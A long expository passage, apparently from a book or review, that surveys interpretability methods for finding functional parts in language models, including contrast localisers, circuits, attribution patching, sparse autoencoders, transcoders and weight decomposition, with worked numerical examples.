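Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) offer another explanation for the damage in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* Some units have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and just storing these outlier values less precisely can ruin a model. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the localiser picks these units because their values are large. If so, zeroing the units would do general damage, whatever they contribute to language.

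Large values alone do not give a unit a high t-value, which weakens the first part of this objection. If we multiply all the values of the unit in the example by 20, the difference between the averages becomes 4 and the standard deviation becomes 10, so the t-value is still 4.4. But some outliers may respond differently to sentences and non-words, and the random sets may contain fewer of them. An experimenter could check this by comparing the language units with random units whose values are similarly large.

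### Localisers for reasoning and social tasks

Neuroscientists have localisers for other networks too. The multiple demand network responds more strongly to hard problems than to easy ones, in arithmetic and many other tasks. The theory of mind network responds when people think about what someone else believes or wants. Researchers find it by comparing brain responses to stories about a person with a false belief and stories about an outdated photograph or map. Both kinds of story describe something that misrepresents the world, but only the false-belief stories involve a mind.

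AlKhamissi and colleagues tried both localisers on ten models, with mixed results. Ablating a counterpart of the multiple demand network should harm performance most on the hardest mathematics problems. They report this kind of specialisation in three models, and specialised social units in four.

A larger test by Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, gave less encouraging results. They studied 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion weights. They zeroed the 1% of units that each localiser ranked highest, and compared the damage with that from zeroing the lowest-ranked or random units. Zeroing the highest-ranked units did not do significantly more harm on any of the six benchmarks. On one set of mathematics problems, zeroing the lowest-ranked units did the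 most harm. Zeroing units from the mathematics localiser also impaired performance on all three theory of mind tests more than zeroing units from the theory of mind localiser did.

One possible reason is that a unit with a large negative activation would rank low, but zeroing it would still change the vector a great deal. Whatever the explanation, the study undermines the inference from a strong response to a causal role. In Craver's terms, a localiser tests whether the task changes the part's activity, but testing whether that activity changes performance on the task requires an intervention.

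### Comparing circuits

Hanna and colleagues prefer to choose parts by their effects. They look for circuits, which are small sets of connections between attention heads, MLP blocks, the input and the output. A circuit for a task should be enough to perform it when every other connection carries values from an altered text that calls for a different answer. They measure this as faithfulness:

F = (m_circuit − m_altered) / (m_intact − m_altered)

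Here m measures performance, such as the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Suppose m is 0.8 in the intact model, −0.7 when the input is "The key to the cabinet", and 0.6 when only the circuit carries values from the original input. The faithfulness is then 1.3/1.5, or about 0.87. Hanna and colleagues accepted the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

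They found circuits for ten main tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Five tasks were formal, meaning they concerned the form of language, such as subject-verb agreement. The other five were functional and required something else, such as knowing a capital city or tracking which object is in which box. If the models had a single network for formal language, the circuits for formal tasks should share many connections with one another and few with the other circuits.

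| Pair of tasks | Shared connections as a share of all connections in either circuit (median) | Faithfulness of one task's circuit on the other task (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Circuits for formal tasks overlapped with one another hardly more than with circuits for functional tasks. But a formal circuit recovered more of the performance on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and the formal tasks formed a separate group when Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by these scores. The differences are small, since a typical formal circuit recovered only about a ninth of the performance on another formal task.

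Every circuit also contained every MLP block, but tasks can share a block and still rely on different neurons inside it. Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis for neurons and found low overlap throughout, but they use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of a component's output, not a hidden unit of an MLP block.

### Attribution patching

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Pengrui Han, Jacob Andreas, Evelina Fedorenko and Andrea de Varda studied the hidden units of six models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks in four domains. Each domain corresponds to a network in the human brain.

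Every problem comes in two versions with different correct answers. In a language task, "Some customers know these" should continue with "men", and "Some customers know this" with "man". An arithmetic problem changes from 132 − 129 to 130 − 129. A physical problem replaces a hollow rubber duck, which floats, with an iron chain, which sinks. In a social problem, the model has to name how Ali feels after he wins a competition in one version and loses it in the other.

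Instead of testing millions of neurons one at a time, Han and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all of them from one run on each version and one calculation of the gradient:

attribution(i) = (z_original(i) − z_alternative(i)) × gradient(i)

The term in brackets is the difference in neuron i's activity between the two versions. The gradient is how much the model's preference for the original answer changes when the neuron's activity rises slightly. If a neuron's activity is 2.0 after "these" and 0.5 after "this", and its gradient is 0.1, its attribution is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.15. A neuron that distinguishes the two versions but does not affect the answer has a gradient of zero, so its attribution is also zero. The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in the neuron's activity, so it can be wrong if, for example, the effect levels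 off.

For each task, Han and colleagues summed the attributions over all problems the model answered correctly in both versions. They kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest totals, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each set has 1,000 neurons, these figures correspond to about 229 shared neurons within a domain and about 58 across domains. Two random sets of that size would share about one.

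### Removing the sets

To check the estimates, Han and colleagues altered the neurons chosen for one task while the model performed another. They replaced each neuron's activity with its value on the alternative version of the second task's problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were not.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on the domain's other tasks (points) | Loss on other domains' tasks (points) |
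|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning has so many tasks that it supplies about two thirds of the pairs within a domain. If each domain counts equally, the average loss within a domain is 19.1 points. The contrast is still large, but it varies by domain. Ablating the language neurons barely affected the other domains, while for social reasoning the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points was not statistically significant.

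Most of the neurons for the four domains were in the same middle and late transformer layers, where the sets were largely distinct. Only the language neurons were also common in early layers. This supports the premise behind the comparison with cortical layers, that neurons for different kinds of task are found in the same layers. It also helps explain why deleting a layer rarely removes just one ability.

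Han and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. They zeroed the top 5% of neurons for either language or physical reasoning. The answer had the physics right but contained grammatical errors when the language neurons were zeroed, and was grammatical but wrong when the physical reasoning neurons were zeroed. Together with the averages in the table, this looks like a double dissociation, though the rubber band question is only one example.

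### Whether the pattern could come from the method

Attribution patching cannot find a neuron that is equally active in both versions of a problem, even if the model needs it. For example, the model has to understand the grammar of the sentences about the rubber duck and the iron chain, but the grammar is much the same in both, so the neurons that process it may score close to zero. The low overlap between the neurons found for language and those found for physical reasoning therefore doesn't show that the model can do physical reasoning without language neurons.

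The main ablation has the same limitation, because replacing a neuron's value with an almost identical one changes almost nothing. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with mean and zero ablation, which do not have this problem. Each cell in the next table shows the percentage-point drop on the domain's other tasks, followed by the drop on other domains' tasks.

| Domain | Value from the alternative version | Mean | Zero |
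|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The selectivity remains under all three methods, which is good evidence that the blind spot did not create it. But performance drops much less than in the main experiment, where most of the damage came from values that point towards the wrong answer rather than from losing the neurons' contribution. Zeroing the physical reasoning neurons lowers the score by less than four points, so the model can evidently do most of these tasks without them.

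Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, so the neurons might reflect only what the problems are about. In one of two tests of this possibility, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which does well on the language tasks but fails nearly all the others. They found a much weaker pattern, mostly due to the language tasks, so the problems alone do not produce the four domains. The comparison can't show much more, because GPT-2 small tends to give the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, which leaves little for attribution patching to explain.

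For the other test, they sorted the tasks into four groups by neuron overlap and compared these groups with the four domains, using a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, while grouping by similarity of wording or meaning scored at most 0.39. Belonging to the same domain still predicted greater neuron overlap after they adjusted for similarity, though least strongly when they used the best similarity measure, which compares whole sentences. Similarity of meaning may therefore explain part of the pattern, but it can't explain all of it.

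### How large the sets are

The 0.1% cut-off is arbitrary, so Han and colleagues also tried others. The overlaps below are averages over the six models, and the losses are for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Share of neurons in each set | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Loss within a domain (points) | Loss across domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
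| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Tasks in the same domain share more neurons than tasks in different domains at every cut-off, but the difference shrinks as the sets grow. No cut-off cleanly separates one domain's neurons from the rest of the model. Removing only the most important neurons causes a selective but partial deficit. Removing more of the ability requires removing neurons that other domains also use.

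Even at 0.1%, two tasks in the same domain share only about a quarter of their neurons. Each task has its own set, and the sets overlap more within a domain than across domains. The phrase "the formal reasoning neurons" would therefore be misleading if it implied that one fixed set served all 20 tasks.

### Whether these are the model's own divisions

Han and colleagues took the four domains from neuroscience. Tasks overlap more within these domains than across them, but this does not show that the domains are the best way to divide the tasks. A different scheme might treat arithmetic, logic and computer code as three separate domains. The grouping by overlap did not use the domain labels, but it had to produce four groups. Han and colleagues also caution that neuroscientists have yet to test many of the 46 tasks on people, so the assignment of tasks to brain networks is partly a hypothesis.

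The choice of tasks matters too. Nine of the formal reasoning tasks are arithmetic, and most of these differ only in the operation, the number of steps or whether the numbers are written as words. Five of the eight language tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural. We would expect the sets of neurons for such similar tasks to overlap a good deal even if the model had no general network for language or formal reasoning.

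This may help explain why Hanna and colleagues found so little overlap between formal tasks, since only two of their five depended on the difference between singular and plural. They also used smaller models and collected enough connections to perform most of a task, while Han and colleagues kept only the most important neurons. Larger sets make domains look less distinct (see the table of cut-offs).

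Han and colleagues did not examine attention heads, and they measured neurons only at the last position of the prompt. In "The keys to the cabinet", they would miss a neuron that recognises "keys" as plural at that word, even if an attention head later carried its result to the end. The sets are therefore at most the final part of whatever performs each task.

If the domains are real, something in training must favour them. Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons stop different computations from interfering with one another, both while the model processes a text and while it learns, but their experiments did not test this. Nothing in these models' training penalises active neurons, so the domains can't be explained by one theory about the brain, which is that specialisation saves energy because only a few cells need to be active at a time.

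### Models with built-in modules

Engineers can also decide in advance what the parts should be. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) replaced each layer of several small language models with four copies of that layer. Each copy, called an expert, has its own attention block and MLP block, and a router sends every token to one of the four. They first trained the experts on 3,055 worked examples in which another model had labelled each sentence as language, logic, social reasoning or knowledge of the world. They then trained the router on the same examples, and finally the whole model on about 939,000 other, unlabelled examples.

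The experts kept much of their specialisation. Removing the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, while removing the social expert slightly increased it. Removing the language expert lowered performance on every benchmark. These experts are better candidates for functional parts than the sets of neurons in ordinary models, because the architecture fixes their boundaries. A transformer can therefore work with such parts, but these results don't show that ordinary training produces them.

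These models also allow a fairer test of the localisers, because the researchers know where the specialised units should be. The multiple demand localiser mostly selected units in the logic expert. The language localiser selected the language expert in early layers and the world knowledge expert in later ones. The theory of mind localiser was less successful at finding the social expert, possibly because it uses only ten pairs of stories. Its failure in an ordinary model is therefore weak evidence that the model has no specialised social units.

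### Where social reasoning ends

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, examined whether theory of mind is separate from pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Someone who says "It's cold in here" may want the window closed, and a listener has to think about the speaker's wishes to realise this. Pragmatics could therefore belong with language or with social reasoning.

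They tested 48 models and found that those that scored higher on theory of mind also tended to score higher on pragmatics (a correlation of 0.68). Theory of mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than two general language tests did, so general ability may not fully explain the correlation. For their localisers, they used GPT-5 to write 100 new stories for each condition instead of the usual ten. They report causal evidence that this larger set can locate theory of mind units, and say their overall results suggest that the two abilities share mechanisms.

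If they are right, a boundary between "language" and "social reasoning" would split a shared mechanism, or at least depend on which of the two we count pragmatics as. The language tasks in Han and colleagues' study test only grammar and word meaning, so the results can't settle this.

### Compared with a brain region

Removing a set of neurons chosen by its effects, like damaging a brain region, can impair one kind of task and largely spare others. Deleting a whole transformer layer rarely does this. Han and colleagues also found that pairs of tasks with high overlap in one model tended to have high overlap in the other five.

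| Property | Brain region | Set of neurons in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One continuous patch of cortex | Scattered over many transformer layers |
| Boundary | Differences in tissue, connections or function | A cut-off that the researcher chooses |
| Connections | Its own inputs and outputs | Reads and writes the same residual stream as every other neuron |
| How researchers find it | By anatomy or by its responses | By its responses or effects only |
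| What could remove it | A stroke or an operation | Only a deliberate selection of its members |

The brain's language network resembles these sets of neurons more closely than any single brain region does, because it also consists of separate areas that researchers identify by what activates them. But neuroscientists who defend the idea of a language network say it responds in much the same way to grammar and word meaning, whereas the neurons for different language tasks in a model overlap by only about 10%. Hanna and colleagues note that this account of the human network is controversial, partly because it relies so heavily on brain scans.

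These studies leave open one of the four tests for a functional part, separability. Han and colleagues measured how much each neuron matters, but not how strongly the neurons in a set are connected. An experimenter could measure this with virtual weights, multiplying one neuron's output vector by the input vector of a neuron in a later layer. They could then compare connections within the set to connections between the set and other neurons. If the connections within the set were no stronger, its neurons would matter for the same tasks but would not form a unit in any further sense.

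## Learned features and weight components as parts

When Han and colleagues enlarged their sets of neurons, the sets for different domains became harder to tell apart. Neurons may be the wrong units for building such sets. Superposition lets a network represent more features than it has neurons, because each neuron helps represent several. If language models work this way, removing even carefully chosen neurons also removes parts of many unrelated features.

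### Three features in two neurons

Suppose that two neurons have to carry three features. The network can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

feature 1 = (1, 0)

feature 2 = (−0.5, 0.87)

feature 3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

When feature 2 is active, the first neuron's activity is −0.5 and the second's is 0.87. A later component reads a feature by multiplying each neuron's activity by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the products. For feature 2, the sum is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, apart from rounding. For features 1 and 3, the sum is −0.5, and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero changes both to zero.

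The table shows how strongly the network can read each feature, when that feature alone is active, after an experimenter zeroes one neuron.

| Neuron zeroed | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Second | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Neither neuron is dedicated to a single feature. Zeroing the first erases feature 1, but that neuron also supplies a quarter of the readings for features 2 and 3. Zeroing the second does more damage than the drop in readings shows, because features 2 and 3 then both produce (−0.5, 0) and no later component can tell them apart.

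Features that share dimensions in this way interfere when they are active together. If features 1 and 2 are both active, their activities add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each feature reads as 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active, the sum is (0, 0) and each reads as 0. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely active at the same time. Language has many such features, because any one sentence lacks most topics, names and grammatical constructions.

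### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations in order to find such directions. It takes a vector x, such as the residual stream after a certain transformer layer, and rebuilds it from a long list of learned features, called a dictionary:

f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The encoder, in the first line, computes an activity for every learned feature, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining activity by that feature's own decoder vector and adds up the results. Training minimises

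loss = |x − x̂|² + λ · S(f)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and S(f) penalises using many features at once. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

For the two neurons, an autoencoder with three learned features could use the three directions in both its encoder and its decoder. Given (−0.5, 0.87), the encoder first computes −0.5, 1 and −0.5. The function σ turns these into 0, 1 and 0, and the decoder returns (−0.5, 0.87).

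To ablate learned feature i, an experimenter subtracts its decoder vector d(i), multiplied by its activity, from the model's vector:

x_new = x − f(i) · d(i)

If only feature 2 is active, f(1) is zero, so ablating feature 1 changes nothing. Zeroing the first neuron would have reduced feature 2's strength by a quarter. The ablation subtracts feature 1's contribution from x, not from the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂, so whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays in place.

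An autoencoder can describe what a vector contains, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder takes the vector that enters an MLP block and predicts the vector that leaves it:

MLP(x′) ≈ W_dec · σ(W_enc · x′ + b_enc) + b_dec

Each learned feature in a transcoder has an input that activates it and an output that it writes, much as a neuron does, and an experimenter can run the model with the transcoder in place of the block. Ablating a feature then removes a step from the substitute computation, but the original block may never have performed that step. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that a transcoder has a different mathematical form from the block it imitates, which makes it hard to relate to the model's own weights. They work mainly at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and propose a rival method, but the objection is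 sound because two different computations can give the same outputs.

### Whether the features belong to the network

A tool might find the model's own features, or it might find one convenient description among many. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for finding the model's own features. The set of features should be unique and complete, and each feature should be atomic, meaning that it doesn't break down into simpler ones. They compared eight autoencoders for the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 learned features, and two for a larger model, Gemma 2 2B.

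To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If a feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks, the rebuilt vector should get closer to the original. If the smaller dictionary already covers that information, it is added twice and the error grows. They found many features of both kinds. For instance, the dictionary with 1,536 features has one for the phrase "make sure" that has no close counterpart in the smallest dictionary, which has 768. On text where that feature was active, the error rose from 2.70 to 3.29 for the smallest dictionary, but only from 2.23 to 2.52 for the larger one.

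Larger dictionaries also split features. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three features in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Removing the single feature would cause a general deficit, while removing one of the three would cause a narrow one. Two experimenters using different dictionaries could therefore disagree about how specialised the same model's parts are.

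Splitting alone might only mean that large dictionaries are more precise, but Leask and colleagues also found features that combine several features of a smaller dictionary. The sparsity penalty favours such combinations. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six features can describe any coloured shape, but two must be active at a time. With nine features, one for each combination, only one must be active, so the penalty is lower, even though "blue square" is no more basic than "blue" and "square".

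They tested for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the decoder vectors of the first. It had 2,304 features, about four of which were active for each of the 49,152 vectors. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into simpler features, including ones for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the simpler features, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the Einstein feature may also include something that the simpler features don't capture.

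### What the dictionary leaves out

The reconstruction error shrinks as the dictionary grows, but more and more slowly. Ablating the whole vector raises the model's loss, and "loss recovered" in the next table is the share of that increase avoided by replacing the vector with its reconstruction instead.

| Learned features | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered, compared with zero ablation | Loss recovered, compared with mean ablation |
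|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 3,072 | 1.89 | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| 12,288 | 1.46 | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 98.0% | 97.0% |

The last doubling of the dictionary reduced the error by only 6%. A recovery of 98% overstates how complete the reconstruction is, because the baseline is a model that has lost its entire residual stream at that layer. Zero ablation also exaggerates that loss, so the recovery looks better than it does against mean ablation. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a stricter measure for GPT-4. When the reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million features replaced the activations in a single layer, the model predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training computation.

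An experimenter who ablates every learned feature related to a task may thus leave some of the relevant information in the error, which no feature describes. If the model still does the task, she can't conclude that it does so without using that information.

### An effect through a dormant path

Searching for directions by their effects can also mislead an experimenter. Suppose a vector has three coordinates, (a, b, c), and the model's output is c + 2b. Both a and c are 1 when the right answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", while b is 0 on every text. The model therefore uses c. The output doesn't depend on a, and b belongs to a dormant path, which would affect the output if any text activated it.

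Now she transplants only the part of the vector that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0) from a "John" text into a "Mary" text. The "Mary" vector (1, 0, 1) has (0.5, 0.5, 0) along that direction, and the "John" vector has (−0.5, −0.5, 0), so the result is

(1, 0, 1) − (0.5, 0.5, 0) + (−0.5, −0.5, 0) = (0, −1, 1)

The output changes from 1 to 1 − 2 = −1, the value it would have if the text had called for "John". The direction seems to carry the name, although the model uses neither of its two coordinates on real text. Transplanting either a or b alone would have had no effect. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda called this an interpretability illusion in 2023. The patch breaks Craver and colleagues' matching condition because it sets b to −1, a value that no text produces.

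Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the definition is too broad because it can also count good explanations as illusions. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. The example suggests why a sparse autoencoder should be less prone to these illusions than a search for whichever direction changes the output most. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct real activations, and because b never varies, including it in a decoder vector would only add to the reconstruction error. The risk returns when an experimenter pushes a learned feature's activation far beyond its usual range.

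One reply to the charge that dictionaries are arbitrary is that two of them can describe real features at different levels of detail, as a map of countries and a map of provinces do. For example, a model could respond both to base64 in general and to digits within it. Leask and colleagues think that autoencoders may be useful without finding canonical units, and recommend choosing the size that suits the task. They studied only two models, did not test the largest dictionaries, and were unsure whether canonical units exist at all. If none exist, no tool can be faulted for failing to find them.

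These replies defend learned features as descriptions. To show that a feature is a functional part, a researcher needs more evidence than a match between its activity and a recognisable label. A learned feature passes the test of notation in one respect, because if we rotate the residual stream, we can rotate the encoder and decoder vectors with it. But researchers who use the same notation can still get different features if they choose different dictionary sizes or penalties.

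### Decomposing the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues try to avoid this by dividing up the model's own weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and a small remainder. These pieces are the weight components, which Bushnaq and colleagues call subcomponents. Each one reads a single direction v and writes a single direction u:

contribution = (v · x) · u

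A neuron fits this description, since its piece of the second matrix in an MLP block reads one hidden unit and writes that neuron's output vector. The decomposition's pieces need not follow the boundaries of neurons or heads, and they can outnumber the matrix's rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

A matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. A separate network estimates an importance g between 0 and 1 for every weight component at every token position. Scaling the component by any number m between g and 1 must then leave the model's output nearly unchanged. A component with g = 1 must therefore stay at full strength, while an experimenter should be able to remove, halve or keep one with g = 0, regardless of what she does to the other unimportant components. Training keeps the total importance low, so that as few components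 as possible count as necessary for any one prediction.

Testing every combination of supposedly unimportant components is stricter than removing them all at once. Suppose component A raises the logit of "Mary" by 5 and component B lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a method that only removes them together could classify both as unimportant. Removing A alone lowers the logit by 5, and removing B alone raises it by 5, so both count as important under the stricter rule.

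Nobody can test every combination of thousands of components, so Bushnaq and colleagues sample some at random and use an adversary to search for others. The adversary is a procedure that gradually adjusts the scaling to do as much damage as possible. Training changes the components until the model withstands these attacks reasonably well.

The rule does not determine which of two redundant parts counts as important. If either A or B is enough for a task, they cannot both have an importance of 0, because then removing both would be allowed. But giving A an importance of 1 and B 0 satisfies the rule, and so does the reverse. The pressure to keep importance low favours choosing only one of them. A similar choice arose with Nam and colleagues' gates for attention heads.

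### What the decomposition found

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four transformer layers and 67 million weights, about half as many as GPT-2 small. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which left about 10,000 weight components in use. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, were important at a given token position.

Many of the components had recognisable roles. One responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and several respond to the first character of an emoticon. In the attention blocks, most components had weights in several heads at once, which suggests that heads perform some computations jointly, and ablating one head at a time would obscure this. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nonzero weights are only weak evidence of such joint computation, so they also traced a few attention behaviours in detail.

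The next table shows how well the model predicts text when parts of the decomposition replace its weights. The last column shows how much of the original training computation would have been enough to train a model that predicts equally well.

| Weight components in use | Prediction error (cross-entropy) | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
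| Important ones, with the others scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The components add up to almost the whole model, but the few that the method marks as important for each token do not fully explain the model's predictions. A more serious weakness is that an adversary can find combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal severely disrupts the output, which the method is meant to rule out. After 20 steps of searching, the altered model's predictions differed from the original ones by a KL divergence of 0.83. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness but doubt that complete robustness is the right goal, because an adversary can add up many tiny, accidental interferences that would never coincide otherwise.

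One example shows why the adversary is useful. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search without the adversary found six weight components that raised this to 0.895 on their own. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female to the next word, and the other two detect the verb and favour a pronoun. These six are an incomplete explanation, because the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005 when the adversary could switch the other components partly on. A search that included the adversary kept 150 components, and even with these, an attack lowered the probability to 0.443.

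The six were sufficient under one kind of ablation, but the prediction still depended on many others, some of which suppress competing answers. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the same problem affects much of the research that identifies circuits by masking everything else. If they are right, the small size of such circuits is partly a result of lenient testing.

### Why weights might be better candidates

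A weight component is part of the model itself in a way that a learned feature is not. The components and the remainder add up exactly to the original matrices, and any subset of them adds up to weights that the same architecture could have had. The weights also stay the same from text to text, while the activations from which features are learned depend on the texts as well as the model. If a collection contains many recipes, an autoencoder may find features for recipes whether or not the model processes recipes differently from other text.

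The method also seems to avoid splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues varied its capacity from half to four times the usual amount, and the number of components in use stayed about the same, whereas transcoders used more features when they had more capacity. The rule about combinations explains why. If training divided one component into ten narrow copies and marked only the appropriate copy as important for each text, the adversary could switch on the other nine and make the output far too large.

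Removing a weight component sets its contribution to the matrix's output to zero, so ablating weights has the problems of zero ablation. Presenting it as a way to avoid choosing a replacement value therefore overstates its advantage.

At equal sparsity, the decomposition predicted text better than transcoders trained in the usual way, but this advantage disappeared when both methods were trained for the same objectives. To test practical use, Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output of one emoticon component so that the model turned emoticons into surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects than the edit, and they acknowledge that they chose a favourable task.

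They also have not shown that the method works on a model of useful size, or that a network must have definite mechanisms for the method to find. They concede in a footnote that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist in realistic networks.

### Ablating clusters

Single features and weight components may be too small to matter alone, as single neurons often are. A proposal from the online forum LessWrong is to group features that are active together and ablate each group as a whole. This would deal with some redundancy, and a group might correspond to a recognisable ability even if its individual features do not.

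In the bracket example, removing two weight components together had a larger effect than removing either alone. After "< u , v", Bushnaq and colleagues' model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing one component lowered this to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. With both removed, the model still predicted a closing mark but favoured the wrong kinds, which is a narrower and more informative deficit than a drop in overall accuracy.

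Being active at the same time is poor evidence that features work together. The heart makes noise with every beat, so a cluster containing both the pumping and the noise would pass any test that only removed the whole cluster, even though the noise doesn't help pump blood. Features for chemistry and for the layout of scientific papers may also be active on the same texts but serve different purposes.

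Features that work together may be active at different token positions. Bushnaq and colleagues group weight components by whether they are important at the same position, and acknowledge that this could miss an induction head, whose query and key operate at different positions. Feature splitting, where a larger dictionary divides one feature into several, causes a related problem. Separate features for digits and letters in base64 would seldom be active on the same token, so clustering by token would keep them apart, even though a smaller dictionary combines them. Clustering over whole passages would group them, but would also include features for everything else the passages have in common.

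Their own groups are a start. One combines weight components from the attention blocks of two transformer layers, all important mainly for opening angle brackets, which shows that a group can cross architectural boundaries. However, they did not tune the setting that controls group size, and they rarely used the groups because single components were already easy to interpret.

A convincing test would define the clusters using one collection of texts and ablate them on another. Because removing any large group of features does some harm, it would compare ablating each cluster with ablating random groups that have the same number of features and are active equally often. It would also ablate parts of each cluster. If removing half of a cluster caused the whole deficit, the other half would not belong to the functional part.

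### A workspace of verbalisable representations

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) propose a much larger part in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They borrow the idea of a global workspace from a theory of consciousness in which many specialised processes in the brain share a small amount of information that a person can report and reason with. They look for something with that role in Anthropic's Claude models and make no claim about whether the models have experiences.

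Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream at transformer layer ℓ affects the final vector at the same and later token positions, averaged over a thousand texts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final / ∂h(ℓ)

Multiplying this by the model's last matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The direction for "spider" makes the model, on average, more likely to write "spider" now or later.

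Because there are more tokens than coordinates, combinations of these directions can produce practically any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the workspace, or J-space, as the vectors that a few of the directions can produce, usually no more than 25, each in a positive amount. It is not a subspace in the mathematical sense, because a subspace contains the sum of any two of its vectors. In the example with two neurons, the three directions together cover the whole plane, but allowing only one at a time gives three separate rays. Adding a point on one ray to a point on another gives a point that lies on neither.

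The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the residual stream, yet it has a large effect on some kinds of reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens although neither the question nor the answer contains the word. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. For 90 such questions, they also found the hidden concept's direction by another method and split it into a part inside the J-space and a much larger remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they held the J-space part fixed.

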